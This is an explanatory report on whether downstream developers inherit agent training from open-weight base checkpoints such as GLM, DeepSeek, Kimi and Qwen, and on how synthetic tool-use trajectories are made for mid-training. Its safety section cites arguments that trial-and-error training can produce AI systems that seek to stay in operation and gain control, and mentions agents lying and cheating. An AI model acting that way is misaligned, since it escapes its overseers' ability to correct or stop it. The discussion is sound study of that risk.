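# Agent training inherited from open-weight base models

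## What is a base checkpoint, and where can agent training enter it?

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are available for anyone to download. The company that made the model usually doesn't release the training data. Training a large model from scratch takes weeks on hundreds or thousands of processors, so many developers instead download a base checkpoint, a copy of the parameters from before the model became a finished product, and train it further.

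Some of these bases have already had agent training. An agent here is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, reading the results and choosing the next step. If the maker of a base (the upstream developer) has trained it on records of such work, whoever builds on it (the downstream developer) inherits that training, possibly without knowing. Whether the downstream developer can still call its model "not agent-trained" depends partly on how the base was trained and partly on what the phrase means.

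### The life of a model

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more likely. The text comes from web pages, books, papers and code. The Allen Institute for AI published the data and checkpoints for every stage of its Olmo 3 model family, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training. Pre-training corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training recipe from NVIDIA.

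Annealing is a phase towards the end of pre-training in which developers lower the learning rate, often to near zero, and tend to bring in better data. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the data usually shifts from general web text to a richer mixture of code, science and reasoning.

In mid-training, the next stage, the model still predicts next tokens, but on a smaller and more selective body of data. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth as many as in pre-training, and then another 50 or 100 billion to adapt the model to long documents. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and "thinking traces" (written-out reasoning) to prepare the model for later training. Agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a task with the plans, tool calls and tool replies, can also enter here. *GLM-4.5* (2025),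 the report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes using synthetic trajectories in the last of three mid-training stages.

Developers usually save the base checkpoint after pre-training, mid-training and a long-document stage, as with Olmo 3 Base. These stages took about 47 days for the larger of the two Olmo 3 models, including a day and a half for mid-training.

Everything afterwards is post-training, which took about nine days for the same model. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations or task solutions. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a textbook chapter, gives an example of the difference. Asked for the capital of France, a base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and then Italy, while a fine-tuned model answers that it is Paris. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL),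 in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Between SFT and RL, Olmo 3 also had a round of preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

SFT and RL are the obvious stages for agent training, and a downstream developer who runs them knows what went into them. Mid-training happens before the developer downloads the base checkpoint, so they may not know what it included.

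### One trajectory, and what a model learns from it

The following short trajectory is adapted from an example in *GLM-4.5*.

1. A user gives the date, June 26, 2024, and asks for tomorrow's weather in Beijing and Shanghai. The prompt also describes one available tool, a function that takes a city and a date and returns a forecast.
2. The model writes a note to itself: it needs to call the function once for each city.
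3. The model writes two function calls, one with Beijing and one with Shanghai, both with the date June 27.
4. The software around the model runs the calls and pastes in the results: sunny and 26°C in Beijing, overcast and 29°C in Shanghai.
5. The model reports both forecasts to the user.

For training purposes this is just text. A chat template, a fixed set of markers showing who produced which part, flattens the five steps into one long string of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Training then lowers a single quantity, the loss:

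L = − Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and mₜ is 1 if that token counts toward the loss and 0 if the developer has excluded it, a practice called loss masking. At step 3, lowering the loss makes the name of the weather function, then "Beijing", then the right date, more probable given the request and the plan. Over many thousands of trajectories with different tools and tasks, a well-formed and sensible call becomes the most likely continuation of any text that describes a tool and a problem. The surrounding software executes whatever call the model writes, so predicting a call has the same effect as making it.

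The training objective alone doesn't distinguish pre-training from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) treats "agentic continual pre-training" and "agentic SFT" as separate stages but gives both the same objective, distinguishing them by their data and purpose. RLHF Book also describes SFT as using the same loss function as pre-training, but with smaller batches, a lower learning rate, and a mask over the prompts so that the model learns to produce answers rather than user questions.

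Mid-training and SFT can share even those settings. In mid-training, Singhal and colleagues put agent trajectories into the model's chat template and compute the loss only on the model's own turns, including tool calls, as they do in SFT. Their mid-training learning rates were 0.00005 for the smaller model and 0.00001 for the larger. RLHF Book gives similar rates for SFT, 0.00001 for OLMo 2 and 0.00005 to 0.00008 for its successor, Olmo 3. An engineer would have trouble telling which stage a single batch of trajectories from such a run belonged to.

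Mid-training and SFT can also draw on the same pool of trajectories. Singhal and colleagues reserve their best trajectories for SFT and use the rest for mid-training. Similarly, in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained Qwen base models on about 300 billion tokens of agent and reasoning data by ordinary next-token prediction. Some of that data was made from trajectories discarded from their own or other teams' post-training datasets.

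Equal objectives do not guarantee equal skill, because how well a model learns from trajectories also depends on how many it sees, the training settings and any later training. The equivalence also applies only to imitation. RL is a different process that rewards the results of the model's own attempts, although a base model can still imitate trajectories that an RL-trained model produced.

### The label "base"

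*On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) defines a base model as one that has had pre-training and no post-training. It counts mid-training as a sub-stage of pre-training that uses a smaller set of unlabeled, typically domain-specific data. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) likewise treat everything before post-training as pre-training, and its product as the base model. Both definitions therefore depend on what counts as post-training. Instruction data and agent trajectories are hardly unlabeled domain text, yet a model trained on billions of tokens of them still counts as a base model if its developer classifies that stage as mid-training.

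Developers also use "base" for checkpoints from different points in training. OpenBMB lists four checkpoints for *MiniCPM5 2B*. The one called "Base" has only been pre-trained, and the mid-trained model is a separate download, while Olmo 3 Base has already been mid-trained. A model labeled "base" can therefore come from before or after mid-training. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* offers two different base checkpoints from a single run, one of them without instruction data. A few releases make the stages clear. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, provides a checkpoint from every major stage, from pre-training to RL.

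The word "base" is also used more loosely. On Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open-weight models, each model's description can include a "base_model" field. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* tells developers to enter the model they fine-tuned. That may be another developer's post-trained model, like the chat model zephyr-7b-beta, which *Model Cards* uses as its example.

The boundaries between training stages are also loosely defined. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that mid-training has no standard definition and define it as an intermediate phase that is shorter than pre-training and typically longer than fine-tuning. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *ReMiT* treats "mid-training" and "annealing" as names for one stage, while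 Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe mid-training as several consecutive annealing-style phases. Token count doesn't reliably distinguish stages across developers, since OpenBMB used 400 billion tokens for SFT alone, four times as many as Olmo 3 used for all of mid-training.

Developers sometimes move data across these lines. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists SFT data as one of five classes of token in the last stage of continued pre-training. Singhal and colleagues limit agent trajectories to 10–15% of their mid-training blend, partly because a blend made mostly of trajectories would amount to a much longer SFT, which can leave the model with less to gain from RL. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning has to run for about as long as pre-training did to teach a finished model certain missing reasoning skills, which makes it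 effectively continued pre-training. The paper recommends mixing reasoning examples into pre-training from early on.

The French company PleIAs went furthest. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a synthetic corpus of almost 80 billion tokens, generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, that includes questions, reasoning and answers. Models trained on it follow instructions after a single stage, with no SFT or RL, so no point in their training counts as "before post-training". These models are mostly small, and the approach may not carry over to large ones.

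### Why anyone would want a reasoner without agent training

The main argument is about safety. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, hold that intelligence and agency are separable, and that much of the benefit of advanced AI, especially scientific help, needs only intelligence. They propose a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. It could also act as a check on agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action does harm. In September 2026 Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, separated RL that teaches reasoning from "agentic training", which teaches a model to act in the outside world. The worry is that trial-and-error training produces systems that behave as if they were seeking goals, and that staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps towards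 almost any goal. LawZero, which Bengio launched in 2025 according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, is one group looking for an alternative. It is unclear how far the argument applies to inherited mid-training, since imitating trajectories is not trial and error. But Bengio also counts imitation as a source of implicit goals, because people pursuing goals wrote the text, and a trajectory records goal pursuit from beginning to end. There is also a simpler, scientific motive. A researcher who wants to measure what RL adds to a model has to know what was there already, and Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open-weight bases do not reveal their pre-training or mid-training data.

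### Three things "not agent-trained" could assert

The narrowest reading, which we call the own-training reading, is that none of the data or tasks the developer used after downloading the checkpoint involved an agent acting with tools. The developer's own records are enough to check whether this is true, given an agreed definition of agent data.

On the lineage reading, the claim covers every checkpoint and training stage the model descends from, including those that another company ran. This is strictly stronger than a claim about the developer's own training, which is only part of that chain. The lineage reading also needs a threshold for what counts as agent training, because ordinary web text may contain an occasional log of an agent session, and the software data in a mid-training blend can include real code changes and build logs, which record work on a task but are not agent trajectories.

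On the skill reading, the model cannot competently use tools when given them and a task that calls for them, regardless of its training history. A model might pick up some ability to use tools from code and manuals without having seen any trajectories, and another might have seen trajectories and retained little. The skill reading also has to specify the test conditions. Qin and colleagues point out that base models struggle with complex instructions and multi-turn tasks because they have had no post-training. A model could therefore fail an agent benchmark as downloaded and do much better after a little tuning.

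Suppose a company called Fennel sells a mathematics assistant. It downloads a base model whose maker mixed 20 billion tokens of agent trajectories into mid-training. Fennel fine-tunes the model on worked proofs and ordinary conversation, then runs RL on problems with checkable answers. None of Fennel's training involves tools, and the company keeps complete logs. Fennel announces that its model is not agent-trained. A customer then connects the model to a calendar and a flight-search function. The model searches, gets an error because the date is in the wrong format, corrects the date, searches again and adds the flight to the calendar. Fennel's statement is true on the own-training reading but false on the lineage and skill readings.

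## What do the developers' reports say is in the Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM bases?

On the lineage reading of "not agent-trained", Fennel's claim depends on how another company trained the model Fennel downloaded. Fennel can't inspect that company's training data, so it has to rely on the company's technical report, launch announcement or model card (the description published with the download).

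Developers' reports on these four Chinese model families differ by family and generation. Zhipu AI reports that it put synthetic agent trajectories into its GLM bases, and DeepSeek reports agent data in its V4 and V4.1 models. Moonshot AI describes such data for its Kimi K2 only in post-training. Alibaba's Qwen team describes agent-oriented mid-training for one coding model. It labels a newer general-purpose base "pre-trained only", which does not rule out agent data in the pre-training.

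### GLM

GLM-4.5 went through three stages of mid-training. In the first, Zhipu joined code files from the same repository into long sequences and added issues, proposed changes and commits from GitHub. In the second, it added synthetic reasoning about mathematics, science and programming contests. In the last, it lengthened the training sequences from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, used more long documents, and added what the *GLM-4.5* report calls "large-scale synthetic agent trajectories". Pre-training and mid-training together used 23 trillion tokens, but the team doesn't give the amount of trajectory data.

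These trajectories were among the last data the model was trained on before post-training. Zhipu used a single learning-rate schedule for pre-training and mid-training, which fell from 0.00025 to 0.000025, so the model trained on the trajectories when each step changed its parameters least. Zhipu then taught tool use again in the first round of SFT, which it describes as a way to give the model basic chat, reasoning and tool-use skills. This suggests that Zhipu did not regard the mid-trained base as a working agent.

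*GLM-5* (2026), the report on the successor model, states that Zhipu pre-trained it on 27 trillion tokens and then mid-trained it in three stages: 1 trillion tokens in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, 500 billion at up to 128,000, and 50 billion at up to 200,000. In the later stages, Zhipu up-sampled long documents and synthetic agent trajectories, so the model saw them more often than their share of the data pool would give. The report doesn't make clear whether the first stage also included trajectories.

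These figures are totals for whole stages, not amounts of agent data. The stages also contained books, academic papers, synthetic long documents, and about 10 million GitHub issues paired with proposed code changes. The GitHub data came to some 160 billion unique tokens, and it doesn't consist of agent trajectories either. If Zhipu gave trajectories the 10–15% share that Singhal and colleagues chose for NVIDIA's blend, the last two stages contained roughly 55 to 80 billion trajectory tokens. This is a guess, and Zhipu may have used a very different share.

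Zhipu writes in *GLM-5* that it filtered strictly to avoid synthetic and AI-generated data in the mathematics and science documents of its pre-training corpus. It added synthetic trajectories in the next stage, so the filtering was not a general exclusion of synthetic data.

In the GLM-5 report, Zhipu also treats mid-training as part of making the base model. GLM-5's base, like GLM-4.5's, goes through pre-training for general language and coding, then mid-training "for agentic and long-context capacity". Zhipu afterwards switched GLM-5 to a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, that needs less compute. It started from "the base model at the end of mid-training" and trained on another 20 billion tokens of the mid-training data. A GLM base in Zhipu's sense has therefore already been trained on the trajectories, and so has the finished model. Someone who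 wanted GLM-5 without that training would need a checkpoint from before mid-training. Zhipu announces GLM-4.5, the smaller GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-5 in the abstracts of the two reports, but mentions no such checkpoint there.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek mentions agent training in its base models in one clause of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which says it improved the models' coding by "incorporating agentic data during the mid-training phase". This applies to both V4-Flash, which it trained on 32 trillion tokens, and the larger V4-Pro, which it trained on 33 trillion.

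DeepSeek does not define "agentic data", which could mean full trajectories or something looser. It also does not say how much of this data it used or whether a model generated it. Zhipu's stage totals set an upper limit on the agent data in GLM-5. There is no comparable limit for V4, because DeepSeek describes lengthening its training sequences from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, then 64,000 and finally a million, but does not say at what point mid-training began.

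DeepSeek discusses mid-training as part of pre-training and begins SFT from "the base model", so V4-Flash-Base and V4-Pro-Base must have been saved after training on the agentic data.

DeepSeek compares these bases with the base of V3.2, an earlier model, but the comparison shows little about the effect of the agentic data. The tests cover knowledge, language, mathematics, code and long documents, and none is a multi-step task with tools. The agentic data was supposed to help with code, but the code results are mixed. V4-Pro-Base scored 76.8 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, against 62.8 for the V3.2 base. On BigCodeBench, where programs have to use software libraries, it scored 59.2 against 63.9. The models also differ in size, architecture and other training data, so neither difference in scores can be attributed to the agentic data alone.

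Many later models build on DeepSeek-V3 (2024), but the V4 report (2026) doesn't support the claim that V3 had agentic mid-training. DeepSeek assembled V4's corpus "on top of" V3's and lists the agentic data among its improvements to that corpus, so this data was probably new in V4. The passage doesn't describe V3's data in enough detail to rule out an earlier, smaller amount.

What holds for DeepSeek V3 may not hold for V3.2. According to *GLM-5*, DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens to adapt V3.2 to sparse attention, which takes less compute than full attention and which Zhipu later adopted. That is more than nine times what the Allen Institute used for all of Olmo 3's mid-training, and more than enough to change what a base has learned. The clearest description of synthetic agent data in V3.2 is second-hand and concerns post-training. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues,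 2026) reports that the technical reports for V3.2, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and two other models show synthetic data at the core of agentic RL, but that the developers have not released these datasets or described in detail how they made them.

The main pre-training corpus of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash includes agent data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the company collected "computer-use trajectories" to improve the model's "multimodal agentic understanding". These typically record a person or program operating a computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. DeepSeek lists them among the data that combines images with text. The corpus contained 45 trillion tokens, with seven text-only tokens for every multimodal one, so about 5.6 trillion were multimodal. DeepSeek does not give the share of trajectories, but even 1% of the multimodal tokens would be 56 billion, over half of Olmo 3's entire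 mid-training.

DeepSeek used multimodal data from the beginning of V4.1-Flash's pre-training, but does not say when it added the agent trajectories. If they were included from the start, the usual distinction between checkpoints from before and after mid-training would not be useful, because both would have been trained on agent data.

The company also filtered out some model-generated text, including the output of weaker models. This filter does not rule out agent data either, since trajectories from people or strong models could pass it. DeepSeek's description of the V4.1 text corpus mentions newer code, commits and libraries but no agent data, so it is unclear whether V4's agentic data carried over.

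### Kimi

Moonshot built Kimi K2 for agent work. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes synthetic tool-use data at length in its section on supervised fine-tuning, which happens after the base is complete, so the description isn't evidence that the base contains such data.

Moonshot lists 15.5 trillion pre-training tokens in four domains: web text, code, mathematics and knowledge. Some of this data was synthetic. Moonshot used a language model to reword knowledge documents in varied styles, and it rewrote mathematical texts as learning notes. Neither description involves tools. The tool-use examples come from a separate pipeline that simulates tools, users and tasks, and Moonshot describes using its output for SFT, which comes before RL.

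In Moonshot's view, pre-training must supply broad general abilities, and post-training must turn them into actions, because planning and tool use are rare in natural data. In Kimi's launch announcement, Moonshot attributes the model's enhanced agentic capabilities to synthetic agent data and RL. It describes pre-training as the foundation that makes RL workable and does not mention agent data when discussing pre-training.

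Moonshot's report does not describe the content of the last 460 billion tokens of pretraining. These comprise an annealing phase of 400 billion tokens in sequences of about 4,000, followed by 60 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000 to prepare the model for long documents. They seem to be additional to the stated total of 15.5 trillion, since Moonshot had already trained on 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate and 5.5 trillion more while lowering it. If so, the list of four domains may not cover them.

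That gap matters because developers tend to bring in their best data during annealing, and Zhipu put GLM-4.5's agent trajectories in the stage where it lengthened the sequences. If Moonshot added agent data to K2's base, one would expect to find it there.

Other details suggest that Moonshot's base contains little or no agent data. The weather example from the previous section would fit into 4,000 tokens, but many longer agent tasks would not, so trajectories would more likely be in the 60 billion tokens of long sequences, which make up about 0.4% of the total. The pipeline that Moonshot describes also produced only tens of thousands of examples. Even 50,000 examples of 32,000 tokens each would total only 1.6 billion tokens, a plausible size for SFT but much smaller than the stages in GLM-5. Moonshot also had a strong commercial reason to advertise any agent data in the base, because it was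 selling the model on its agent skills, but the report still places the data in SFT after a revision in February 2026.

Kimi K2's base therefore probably had little or no deliberately added agent data, though the evidence is circumstantial. Moonshot has not reported any agentic mid-training of the base.

Kimi K2's pre-training included synthetic data, and its training as a whole included synthetic tool-use data. It is easy to merge these statements into the mistaken claim that its pre-training included synthetic tool-use data. Kimi K2 is also easy to confuse with Kimi-Dev, a separate coding model that Singhal and colleagues list among models with an agentic mid-training stage. Their list includes neither Kimi K2 nor DeepSeek-V3, but they offer it only as a set of examples.

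Moonshot published Kimi-K2-Base, which it recommends to people who want full control over fine-tuning, and the post-trained Kimi-K2-Instruct. Developers who start from the base avoid all the agent training that Moonshot has documented for K2, while those who start from Instruct inherit the synthetic trajectories and the RL. Moonshot most likely saved the base after training on the 460 billion tokens whose contents it doesn't describe, since developers usually save the base at the end of pre-training.

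None of this is evidence about later Kimi models. Moonshot soon updated K2's weights to improve agentic coding, and DeepSeek's reports list Kimi-K2.6 and Kimi-K3 among the strongest open models of 2026. A maker can add a training stage between versions, so a developer who builds on K3 needs evidence about K3.

### Qwen

Alibaba describes agent-oriented mid-training most directly in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which covers a coding model. According to the report, the Qwen team started with the pre-trained base of a general model, Qwen3-Next, and used mid-training to adapt it to reasoning about code, to whole repositories and to "agent-style interaction patterns".

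The Qwen team kept most of the data natural and tried to add only as much synthetic data as the model needed to perform common user tasks reliably. It reasoned that natural data makes a model more robust but does not fully match what users ask for. The team limited synthetic data because, although such data can greatly improve performance on the tasks it targets, too much can narrow the model, make its responses less varied and make it harder to fine-tune for other tasks.

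Singhal and colleagues describe Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5 and similar models as having a mid-training stage with hundreds of billions of tokens of "agentic, long-context data". Going by the developers' own reports, this data includes much more than records of tool use. The Qwen team used mostly natural data, and a good part of GLM-5's mid-training consisted of code, issues and long documents. The number of tokens of agent trajectories may therefore be far smaller than the total.

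The Qwen3-Next base predates this stage, so a developer who starts from that base avoids the stage. But the account of the coding model does not establish whether Qwen3-Next's own training included agent data.

Lyu and colleagues, citing Alibaba's technical report, write that the 32-billion-parameter model in the older Qwen3 series had RL on synthetic tool-use data, which again places the data in post-training. They also write that they skipped SFT because "Qwen3 base models" already call functions well and keep to the required format. This does not show that Qwen3 could use tools before post-training, because they almost certainly used "base" loosely to mean the models they started from. They name those models as Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, without the word "Base" that Alibaba adds to base downloads such as Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They also ran them in a "non-thinking" mode, which switches off written-out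 reasoning and is a feature of finished models. The experiment in which Su, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen bases on 300 billion tokens of agent and reasoning data does not show early tool use either, because they added that data to bases that had already been released.

Qwen3.5 is harder to classify. The 9-billion-parameter model and three smaller ones came out in March 2026, according to a copy of the *Qwen3.5* project page. On the card of the 9-billion-parameter base, Qwen describes it as a "pre-trained only model" and recommends it for fine-tuning and research, not for direct interaction. But Qwen adds that it had already trained the model's control tokens, including the markers that open and close a turn in a conversation. Qwen uses the same wording for the 2-billion-parameter base.

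Training the markers in advance reduces the need to fine-tune their embeddings, according to the fuller model card in Unsloth's *Qwen3.5-9B-Base*, a repackaged copy. An embedding is the list of numbers a model stores for each token and adjusts during training. If a marker never occurs in the training text, its embedding stays close to its arbitrary starting values and the model doesn't learn what the marker means. This is a problem for developers who use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small number of added parameters and often leaves the embeddings unchanged.

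To train the turn markers properly, Qwen had to show the model sequences that contain them. The obvious source is text laid out as conversations, so this "pre-trained only" base has probably seen chat-formatted data. That is only weak evidence of agent training, because a conversation can run to many turns without a tool call. But Qwen names the turn markers only as examples of the control tokens it trained, so the full set could include markers for tool calls.

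A developer who wanted a checkpoint "as close as possible to a clean base model" pointed out another problem with the card to the Qwen team on the model's discussion page. The card describes the model as pre-trained only, but its overview lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". That line may be left over from the finished model's card, but readers can't tell from the card alone which stages the base went through. Even the label "pre-trained only" wouldn't rule out mid-training, since many developers, including DeepSeek, count mid-training as part of pre-training.

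Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba kept the weights of the newest Qwen generation's 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, so outside developers can't build on it and inherit its training. Alibaba did release the weights of a smaller Qwen4 model for coding and local use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Developers who build on that model will need documents about Qwen4 to learn what training they inherit, because the Qwen3.5 card and the Qwen3-Coder-Next report cover earlier models.

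### The record by model

The table treats all training before SFT as part of the base. Most rows come from the developer's own report or model card. The DeepSeek-V3 row comes from the *DeepSeek-V4* paper, and the DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 rows come from Lyu and colleagues.

| Model | Date | Agent data in the base? | Stage of the known agent data | Tokens | Base and its position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
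| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | Yes, synthetic trajectories | Last mid-training stage, with 128,000-token sequences | No amount for trajectories | After mid-training |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | Yes, synthetic trajectories | Mid-training, mainly the later stages | Whole stages: 1 trillion, 500 billion, 50 billion | After mid-training |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | No support for it in the V4 report | None known | None | Not clear |
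| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | Not clear | RL | No amount | Before RL |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Yes, "agentic data" | Mid-training | No amount; 32 or 33 trillion in all | After mid-training |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | Yes, computer-use trajectories | Pre-training | No amount; 45 trillion in all | After pre-training |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | Not mentioned | SFT and RL | Last 460 billion of pre-training undescribed | Kimi-K2-Base released, before SFT |
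| Qwen3 | 2025 | Not clear | RL, for the 32-billion-parameter model | No amount | Before RL |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 2026 | Yes, data for agent-style interaction | Mid-training | Hundreds of billions for the whole stage, according to Singhal and colleagues | Starts from the Qwen3-Next base, which precedes this stage |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 2026 | Not clear; trained chat markers | None known | None | Released as "pre-trained only" |

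### How much silence is worth

A maker's statement that it used agent data is strong evidence, because a company has little reason to invent it. Silence is harder to read. Its value depends on how likely the maker would have been to mention agent data if there had been any, and Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let A stand for "the base contains deliberate agent data" and S for "the maker's documents do not mention it". Then

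odds of A after reading = odds of A before reading × P(S | A) / P(S | not A).

A developer that used no agent data will rarely say so, so P(S | not A) is close to 1. How strongly silence counts as evidence against agent data therefore depends almost entirely on P(S | A), the chance that a developer that used agent data would not mention it.

Suppose a developer starts with a 50% probability that a base was trained on agent data. If a maker that used such data would mention it 80% of the time, silence lowers that probability to about 17%. If the maker would mention it only 30% of the time, silence lowers it only to about 41%. These percentages are invented, but they show why silence can be stronger evidence in some cases than in others. Kimi K2 is closer to the first case because its report is long and its maker was keen to talk about agents, though the 460 billion undescribed tokens weaken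 the inference. A model card with a few lines on training is closer to the second.

A developer who picks up an undocumented base at the end of 2026 has more reason to expect agent data in it than one who did so in mid-2025. Zhipu expanded its mid-training between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. DeepSeek introduced agentic data in V4's mid-training, then added computer-use trajectories to V4.1-Flash's main corpus.

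When a report doesn't mention agent data, readers may be right to infer that the developer added none on purpose, but the web text used in training could still contain stray agent logs. The reports also don't establish how well a base model can act as an agent, even when its mid-training is reported to have included agentic data.

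## How is synthetic tool-use data made and mixed into mid-training?

Records of agents at work, called trajectories, are rare on the web, so a developer who wants to train a base model on them has to make them. Language models can write every part of a trajectory, but the tool outputs are the hardest part to get right, because real outputs come from software and an invented one may not resemble anything a real tool would return. The main methods differ mostly in where they get these outputs.

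### Simulated tools

The simplest source of replies is a simulator that stands in for the tools. Moonshot used one to make Kimi K2's SFT data, and the *Kimi K2* report explains the method step by step:

1. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub. They follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside software. The company then generated more than 20,000 synthetic tools, starting from broad fields such as financial trading and robot control and working down to particular applications.
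2. It created thousands of agents by combining different sets of tools with different system prompts, the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation.
3. It generated tasks for each agent, from simple to complex. Every task came with a rubric that listed the criteria for success and the expected pattern of tool use.
4. A language model played a user with a particular personality and way of talking. The agent worked on the user's task, and the simulator answered its tool calls. The simulator kept track of what earlier calls had changed, so a canceled order would stay canceled, and it sometimes returned partial failures.
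5. A judge model compared each trajectory with the rubric, and Moonshot kept only those that met the criteria for success.

Moonshot acknowledges that simulated tools are not fully realistic. For coding tasks, it also used real sandboxes, which are isolated environments where the agent's code runs and passes or fails its tests.

Mid-training data can also come from simulated tools. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, unrelated to Kimi K2. The models' developers took workplace tasks from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and matched them to real MCP tools that they had tested. A language model then wrote requests that needed several tools but didn't name them, and an answer key with the correct tool calls. Some requests left out one to three necessary details, so the agent had to ask for them.

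The real tools were too unstable to call at this scale, so the team replaced them with "virtual tools" simulated by a language model. For each call, the model read the real tool's documentation and the conversation history, checked for missing or made-up arguments, and wrote a realistic reply for the mid-training data.

### Documents rewritten as tool use

Many ordinary documents describe a procedure that an agent could carry out. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, sampled about 250,000 passages of web text and found that around 14% contained explicit multi-step workflows. One example is the procedure for claiming back hospital costs.

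Their method, GEM, first filters out passages without such a procedure. A model then lists the steps in each remaining passage and defines tools that could perform them. For the hospital claim, these might include one function that looks up a patient's policy and another that submits a form. GLM-4.6, a finished model from Zhipu, writes the entire conversation at once, including the tools' replies. Another pass makes this trajectory harder, with vaguer requests, more tools and longer chains of calls. Finally, a program checks that every call matches a tool's definition, and a judge model rejects trajectories in which the agent made up an argument to a call.

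Xu and colleagues also trained a small model on 10,000 of these conversions to turn a passage directly into a trajectory, at much lower cost. They tested their data only in SFT, but the method could also produce mid-training data.

In *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote documents specifically for mid-training. They collected web pages, PDFs and code, and kept mostly technical material such as manuals and tutorials. Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model, graded each document and noted what it revealed about tools: their interfaces, their commands, the order of steps, and whether a reader could infer what the tools would return. A rule-based planner then decided how many examples to make from each document. It assigned more to better documents, but allowed at most one multi-turn trajectory per document. Qwen3-235B wrote the examples. Some are short exercises, such as choosing a tool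 or finding the right value for an argument, and others are full trajectories.

Synthetic data can sit next to the original text in the same training sample. One sample begins with an old guide to setting up OpenVPN, a program for encrypted connections, continues with a question about extracting a parameter, and ends with a trajectory that uses tools. Because this sample is both a web page and agent data, it is difficult to say exactly how much agent data such a corpus contains.

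In a second branch, Jiang and colleagues start from definitions of real programming interfaces and MCP skills. GPT-5 grades each group of tools and identifies which kinds of task the group could support. A program sets the number of trajectories for each kind, favoring multi-turn ones, and GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 write them. Further checks reject trajectories with missing arguments, turns in the wrong order or inconsistent tool replies.

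### Executable environments

Developers can avoid invented replies by building software for the agent to use. One method in *K2-Horizon* needs only the name of a domain, such as flight booking. A model designs a database for that domain and fills it with data. It then writes functions that read and change the database, and the agent sees only these functions.

The pipeline then identifies functions whose outputs can be used as inputs to other functions. A flight search, for example, might return the flight number that a booking function requires. The pipeline builds each task from a chain of these functions, so no task can depend on a tool that doesn't exist. A model writes the user's request and a program that checks the outcome. The pipeline keeps the task only if a reference solution runs and the checker accepts the resulting database but rejects the original one. Agents also attempt each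 task several times, and the team discards any task the agents never solve. The report presents this method as a source of data for both mid-training and post-training.

Jiang and colleagues put trajectories from Agent World Model, a similar collection of synthetic environments, into their mid-training corpus, and later used 526 of the environments for RL.

An environment can also be as simple as a search engine. For K2-Horizon's mid-training, an agent searched the pre-training corpus, read documents and answered follow-up questions from a simulated user. The developers wanted conversations of up to 512,000 tokens, which was longer than the agent could handle well. So they gave it only the recent part of the conversation, up to 100,000 tokens, and its own summaries of earlier findings, but recorded the full conversation. This produced 1.84 million trajectories with 116 billion tokens. Another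 45,000 trajectories came from an agent operating live public websites.

### Pull requests turned into work sessions

Software developers leave partial records of their work in pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a description and often a discussion. A pull request contains the final change, and perhaps the commits that led to it, but not how the developer found the right files or what they were thinking.

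*daVinci-Dev* (2026) reconstructs that process from merged GitHub pull requests, excluding those made by bots. For each one, the team identified the files that the finished change modified and retrieved their contents from before the first commit. Qwen3-235B summarized the whole change and rewrote uninformative commit messages such as "fix" or "update". The team then arranged the material in the order an agent would encounter it: the problem, the relevant files, the summary, and the edits in sequence. The resulting dataset contains 68.6 billion tokens.

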